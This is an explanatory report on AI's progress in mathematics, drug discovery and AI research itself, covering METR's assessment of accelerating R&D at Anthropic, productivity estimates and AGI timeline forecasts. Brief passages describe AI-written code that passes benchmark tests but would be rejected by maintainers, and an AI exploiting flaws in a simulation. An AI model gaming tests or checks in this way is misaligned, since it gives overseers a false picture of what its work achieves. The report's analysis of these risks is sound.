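Some mathematicians also asked whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. The dispute shows that even when Lean has confirmed a proof is correct, people have to decide whether it answers the question they cared about.

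### Drugs and laboratory science

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

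The evidence that rentosertib works comes from a trial of 71 patients, which Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Over twelve weeks, the volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. But each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so the benefit could turn out to be smaller or absent.

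*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that, across the industry, molecules discovered with AI had succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That was well above the historical average. In Phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40 percent had succeeded, close to the historical average. The Phase 2 sample was small, but the pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing molecules before it became good at working out what causes a disease.

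Other systems propose hypotheses for people to test. Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents to suggest, criticise and rank ideas (Gottweis et al., 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer matched the one they had reached through years of experiments but had not yet published. However, an earlier paper by the same team contained an important part of the answer, so the match is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

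Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse, does more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to search for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature, proposed drugs and experiments, analysed the results and used them to suggest what to try next. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate. People carried out the physical experiments on cells in a dish, so this work doesn't show whether the drug helps patients.

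Replication benchmarks test whether AI can reproduce published research, which means carrying out a whole study rather than answering questions about one. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported scores below 20 percent on these benchmarks. Later models have surpassed the ones tested, so the scores are a baseline for measuring progress but a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

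### Whether AI's research ideas hold up

Two linked experiments compared AI and human research ideas directly. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed a mixture of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts', and perhaps slightly less feasible.

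*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the follow-up by the same three researchers, randomly assigned AI and human proposals to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, erasing the AI's lead and reversing it on many measures.

The experts who judged the proposals on paper were therefore misled about the AI's ideas in particular. This is a problem for any field that selects ideas by asking people, or other AI systems, which ones sound good. The experiments used 2024 models and covered one branch of computer science, where a project takes weeks. They can't settle how well current models choose research questions, but the same method could be used to test this.

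### Whether discoveries have sped up

Famous successes don't prove that a whole field is moving faster. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used public records to study whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Cunningham and Rush, examined how the numbers of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had changed over time.

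People can usually check discoveries in all three fields quickly, so any acceleration should show up there first. A rise in these fields would not prove that biology or materials science had sped up as well. The study also came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and everything that followed it, so it cannot reflect their effects. Only weeks earlier, during the World Cup final on July 19, Alpöge had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture was a decades-old claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed.

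Counts of discoveries are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's October release would add hundreds of results to a count in one day, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add one. A count may rise because a company saved up results and published them together, because more people are searching, or because they are searching for different things. Even so, it would be hard to explain 234 solved problems in one release, at no more than about $1,000 each by Leech and colleagues' estimate, unless AI had raised the rate at which mathematicians can settle open questions.

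### Why mathematics moved first

AI's success in mathematics surprised many forecasters and mathematicians, but the order in which AI has succeeded in different fields makes sense. In mathematics, automatic checking lets developers train a model on a huge number of problems, whereas a biologist who wants to reward a model for correct predictions about a new drug has to wait for the experiment.

A high failure rate also matters less when results are cheap to check. OpenAI's model produced something publishable on about one problem in eleven. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, each result cost at most about $11,000, failures included. A drug company with the same hit rate would have to run about eleven clinical trials for each success, and some of the failures would expose patients to drugs that didn't help them. The failures would also be harder to recognise, because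 a trial that finds no benefit might have used the wrong dose or too few patients, whereas a mathematician can discard a proof that Lean rejects.

Mathematics has advantages besides ease of checking. Nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is written down, whereas a laboratory scientist also depends on unrecorded skills and observations. Mathematicians have also spent centuries compiling lists of precise, important questions, and few other sciences have a list of 4,000 open problems ready for a model to work on. An AI that solves problems well can therefore achieve a great deal in mathematics without being good at choosing them.

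Some fields between mathematics and medicine have results that are fairly easy to check. Programmers can test software, engineers can simulate a circuit before they build it, and cryptographers can demonstrate an attack on a code, which is one reason AI could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026. Similar success is most likely to come next in these fields. But a simulation is only as accurate as the model of the world behind it. If that model is flawed, an AI optimising a design in the simulation may find one that exploits the flaw, and engineers will discover the mistake only after building it.

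AI could speed up drug development even if each trial remains as slow and expensive as it is now, because a better scientist needs fewer trials. If 40 percent of Phase 2 trials succeed, a company needs an average of 2.5 trials to get one drug through Phase 2. If AI understood diseases well enough to raise the rate to 80 percent, the company would need 1.25, half as many. A sustained rise in the Phase 2 success rate would therefore be better evidence that AI's progress in mathematics was spreading to medicine than a proof of another famous theorem would be.

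## How AI that does AI research could close the remaining gap

AI research has some of the features that helped AI succeed in mathematics. Much of the work is programming, a computer can score many of the results, and experiments don't require years of waiting, as clinical trials can. An AI that became superhuman at AI research might then build systems that are superhuman at other kinds of research. *Recursive self-improvement*, the modern name for Good's intelligence explosion, means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

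### The loop and its arithmetic

A lab uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so its researchers find improvements sooner. They build these into the next model, which is better at the same research, and the lab then repeats the process with that model.

Each turn of the loop makes the AI better, but the turns don't necessarily get faster. Suppose a lab doubles the quality of its software, in the sense that it gets the same performance from half as much computing, and that this takes ten months. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the second takes 8 months, the third takes 6.4, and so on. With T for the first interval, the total is

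T + 0.8T + 0.8²T + … = T / (1 − 0.8) = 5T

If the first doubling takes 10 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 50 months. If each instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the total time has no limit and progress slows. Ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, would take about 45 months in the first case and nearly 22 years in the second. No technology can double for ever, so the ratio must eventually rise above 1, but a lab could achieve that thousandfold improvement before it does.

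Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling usually takes more research than the last, by a factor of k. Better software also increases the research done each month, by a factor of m. The ratio of the next doubling's time to the last one's is therefore k/m, and progress accelerates only if m is larger than k.

Diminishing returns determine k, while m depends on experiments and on how much of the work AI can do. If a lab has fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software lets it run twice as many AI researchers, but they have to share the same chips for their experiments. Economists often model such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies research by the square root of two, about 1.41.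 The ratio k/m is then 0.8 if the next doubling needs 1.13 times as much research, and 1.2 if it needs 1.7 times as much. Fairly small differences in how fast ideas get harder to find can therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down. Forecasters call an explosion on a fixed stock of chips a "software-only singularity".

Partial automation also limits the speedup. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and the rest has to wait for them, even infinitely fast AI can speed up research by at most ten times. But each new task that AI takes over speeds up the lab further, so progress can accelerate as automation spreads and then slow once there is nothing left to automate.

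AI could also double a lab's pace of research once without increasing it further. Evidence of a runaway feedback loop would have to show that the pace is still rising and that AI is causing the rise.

### How much research work AI can do

The best-known measure of what AI can do unaided is METR's *time horizon*, the task length at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how it is calculated. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to how long the task took people.

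The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

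The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact length, although some tasks had few attempts and on some nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The trend could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

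METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so they lag on this work but may not have reached a limit. Still, AI researchers routinely have to design good tests, so a lab that can't delegate this to AI hasn't automated its research.

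OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' own work. In October 2026, its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

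OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would have needed, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The rise would overstate the agents' improvement if the researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they had started handing over harder tasks. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time can save less than 46 percent of the work, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures, since AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

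None of this evidence shows that the loop is accelerating. A steady doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, and models could become very good at research tasks without making the next model arrive any sooner. Showing acceleration would require measuring the pace of a lab's progress from the inside.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They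 would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the drop might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

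Anthropic had also introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, which could have caused a one-off jump in scores rather than a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because their scores keep climbing afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump fits quite well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

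METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an earlier speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a technique can raise the pace for a year or two without AI doing any of the research.

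Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

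METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A reputation for rapid progress might please investors, but it might also lead to regulation, and Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusions. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of the same document to work out that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from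 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment is the best evidence so far that progress has sped up inside a leading lab, but it is much weaker evidence about the ratio k/m, because the pace could double whether the loop is about to run away or level off. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a pace 1.7 times the historical rate because of AI alone, and in some of their calculations they assume that the figure was only 1.2 in May. If both numbers are right, the pace rose quickly within six months. A strengthening loop would produce such a rise, but so would Anthropic automating many easy tasks in that time. METR reports that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described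 "signs of life".

The index is also an imperfect measure of progress. Its points have no natural size, so gaining twice as many a year need not mean twice as much progress in anything else. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, and all of them reward well-specified work. As an example of the difference this makes, METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 finding that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

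### A different picture at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

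A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have meant newer models than the October report covered. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI can do a large part of the work while overall progress continues at its old rate. An internal index is better evidence about the pace than a remark in an interview. At the end of 2026, one leading lab had measured a marked acceleration and another had not.

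### Whether AI caused the speed-up

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute grows as before, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of about two to three.
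2. Software improvements need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or about four to nine times.
3. After months of faster progress, the easy improvements are gone. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as in ten days without AI. Greenblatt calls this *serial labour acceleration*. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because people get in one another's way. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic even a fourfold gain.

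Anthropic's staff report a figure close to Cotra's. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they used emoji to say how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported gain had reached twelvefold. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli doesn't believe them. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but two weeks later he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people had changed their forecasts too quickly.

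Tadepalli tests the self-reports by asking how many researchers a lab would give up to keep its AI. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98 percent of its researchers rather than give up its best models. The figure is consistent with output growing with the square root of the number of staff, since a fiftieth of the researchers would then do about a seventh of the work. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept such a trade.

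OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent, though he expects the true gain to be somewhat larger. The estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. The trade-off is also hypothetical, and people may be no better at imagining a smaller team than at estimating their own speed.

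In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic staff about what the company's models could do and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Controlled experiments would be better than self-reports, but they are becoming hard to run. In METR's early-2025 study, developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated the study with newer tools, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. METR thinks the developers had probably become faster, but describes the new data as only very weak evidence of how much faster.

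Code output offers another way to estimate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated the resulting gain for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a gain of 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83, and the other standard formulas also give gains above two. Kwa assumes that each line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but Anthropic says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The estimate also leaves out any help with work other than coding, so the true gain could be higher or lower than 2.83, though that figure is well below ten.

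If the researchers are only two or three times as fast, something else must explain much of the speed-up, or the speed-up must be smaller than METR thinks. Tadepalli suggests the other cause could be experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but not in its experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, experimental compute at twice its usual trend would multiply overall progress by 1.24. Multiplying this by the 1.10 to 1.12 from OpenAI's survey gives roughly 1.4, which is below METR's main estimate of 1.9 but matches the figure for all developers' models.

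Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would be foolish not to buy more chips for experiments once AI had made its researchers more productive. That is plausible, but it would mean that AI caused some of the increase in compute. METR's staff also saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, and they still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If experiments drive the acceleration instead, it can last only as long as the lab's supply of chips keeps growing unusually fast. A lab can copy an AI researcher at little cost, but more experiments require more chips, electricity and money.

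He also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind by mid-2026 and then produced models that did very well on benchmarks. If progress depended mainly on better internal AI, Anthropic and OpenAI should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that they may still have a lead in unreleased models. DeepMind's own AI may have helped it catch up, as Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests. Catching up is also easier than leading, so this episode is better evidence about how long a lead lasts than about whether AI speeds up research.

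Lifland and colleagues can answer several of these objections, because their simplest forecast doesn't depend on what caused the speed-up. It extends the recent pace without further acceleration and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) within about a year. They accept that staff may exaggerate their own gains, and they use these self-reports in only some of their methods. But the forecast does depend on the pace continuing, which brings back the question of what caused it.

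### From AI research to everything else

A SAR would excel at improving AI but might know little about chemistry or submarines. The AI Futures Project expects that it would fairly soon produce top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top experts at virtually everything. The project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as a further milestone in AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer.

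According to Tadepalli, people who expect a long wait usually dispute this assumption. They think progress outside AI research depends on things a lab can't get through more reasoning, above all data from the relevant fields. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, and its results are not evidence about this step. The assessment therefore gives no reason for someone who believed before November that AI would become superhuman at programming and then stall to change their mind. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

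The step could be easy because a SAR would work on finding better training methods. Current methods need huge numbers of examples and clear rewards, but people manage to become experts in fields with little data and slow feedback, so some way of learning under those conditions must exist. A lab with thousands of superhuman researchers could look for it while also building simulations, commissioning experiments and paying specialists to grade the AI's work. Most of what a TED-AI needs to know is already in books and papers, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a model can get by combining what is written down.

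That reply is strongest in fields where the knowledge exists but is hard to use, and weaker where nobody has the relevant facts. No learning method, however efficient, can work out from existing data how an untested drug will affect patients over five years. Waiting for such results would slow even a superhuman scientist, but TED-AI only has to match human experts, who face the same delays. Matching their judgement is harder, because experts in medicine or engineering develop it over years of seeing which ideas work, and often can't explain what they learned. An AI would have to learn that skill from records that mostly leave it out, or gain the experience itself.

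A SAR could also misjudge its own success. In AI research, it can train a model and measure the result. To build a better biologist, it would need a test of good biology, and AI already does well on the tests that are quick to run. A system that optimised for those tests could produce research that impressed reviewers but failed in the laboratory. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiments, AI-generated proposals similarly lost their lead once people carried them out. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design useful tests, which is therefore more worrying for this step than the task's small place in the evaluation suggests.

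Developers could gather evidence about the step before anyone builds a SAR. They could train a model to make good research decisions in AI, where results come back within days, and then test whether it also chose better experiments in chemistry or biology without extra training in those fields. If the skill carried over, the AI Futures Project's assumption would look much more plausible. If it didn't, each science might need its own training experience, which is slow to collect, and the loop could run very fast inside the labs well before it sped up most of science.

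## When forecasters expect it, and how good their forecasts have been

Forecasts current in 2026 for when AI will surpass top experts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Different thresholds explain only part of the spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the think tank RAND, found wide disagreement even among colleagues who share a definition and look at the same data.

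### What the labs' leaders expect

Amodei's dates for powerful AI have slipped slightly, while his wording has become firmer. In October 2024, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026, Amodei called powerful AI likely if scaling laws held for another year or two, which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. None of these statements included a probability.

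Hassabis used to expect AGI in five to ten years, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still lists as open. By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. His definition of AGI includes scientific originality, so he was predicting AI that matches great scientists by about 2029. Legg's forecast is for minimal AGI, a much lower bar. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for its automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast, but the company announced its research intern in September 2026, as scheduled.

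Lab leaders see unreleased models before anyone else does. They also raise money from investors who want to hear that the technology is close.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. For each milestone, respondents give three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Many curves can fit the same three points, and there are several ways to average differing forecasts.

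*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Assuming that science continued undisrupted, they gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The same survey gave 2116 as the year by which there is a 50 percent chance that all occupations will be fully automatable. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beat people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date also allows for economic deployment, but "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps people think of nurses and judges when asked about "occupations" and of tests when asked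 about "tasks." The change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, and different ways of asking about a single definition move it by another 10 to 15.

Surveys can give similar headline dates for very different levels of machine ability. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90 percent by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about the same date for a much harder threshold.

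### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

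*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

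The panel's date of 2050 leaves out the first step. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. A straight line between the panel's dates puts the overall chance at 50 percent in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself once had a similar problem. It reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But it had asked them what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. An expert who expected 23 percent of colleagues to choose it could have answered 23 percent while thinking the scenario had no chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed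 this out, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasting sites

Sites such as Metaculus let anyone make predictions, combine them, and reward accuracy. The combined forecasts reflect news sooner than annual surveys do and have a good record on short-term questions. Metaculus users' median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

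Forecasting sites need questions that can be clearly settled, so they replace "AGI" with a list of concrete tests, which are usually easier to meet than the broader idea. That alone would make Metaculus's date earlier than a survey's. Real-money markets have a further problem with distant dates, because a bet on 2045 ties up the money until then. As a result, few people trade, and a rich participant with a stake in AI can shift the price.

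### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest forecast extends the current trend. METR's time horizon was up to 27 hours in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, would take about 6.2 more doublings. At the current rate, that would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would take until mid-2030. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, it would take 17 months.

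There is little evidence for choosing one of these curves over another. METR's early data cannot show which is right, according to the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which gives each task its own difficulty instead of treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard. It is also unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as replacing a researcher. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its longer tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might therefore not be able to do a person's job for three years.

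### From Bio Anchors to AI 2027

Some forecasters model what drives a measured trend instead of extending it. In 2020, Cotra used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need, then projected when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2053. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that both forecasters were nearly right about spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about software. They assumed that algorithms improved by 30 percent a year, when the true figure was around 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve less than fourfold at the first rate and about 240-fold at the second.

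*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of this kind. It describes month by month how AI could automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the contributors, 2027 was the single most likely year for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, but his median was already 2028, and others on the team had later medians. Many readers took 2027 to be the group's central estimate, but the post says they could think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

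The group's forecasts then moved later, then earlier again. In December 2025, a new version of its AI Futures Project model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", defined as AI that a company would keep using to write software even if the alternative were to lay off all its software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. New measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half months previously assumed. Kokotajlo also made a judgement that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year rather than three, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

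In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they added methods that use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that a SAR, an AI that does AI research better than the best human team, would exist before 2029.

### How METR's estimate became a date

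Then came METR's assessment of Anthropic. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published it, all the authors of the AI Futures Project's new update forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which matches or beats top experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The reasoning runs as follows:

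1. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, at about 29 points a year instead of about 15, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports.
2. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the extra speed. The extra is 0.9, and 80 percent of it is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.
3. The AI Futures Model simulates progress many times, with different values for the quantities nobody knows. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026.
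4. In those simulations, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because that implies slower growth than most of the selected simulations showed.

They compared this result with simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do gave late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

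The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic. If something about that company misled METR, it would distort the other calculations too. The result also depends heavily on step 1. METR allowed for a true pace of 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80 percent share, the contribution from AI would range from 1.24 to 2.6 times, and the low end is about what the paper assumed for May.

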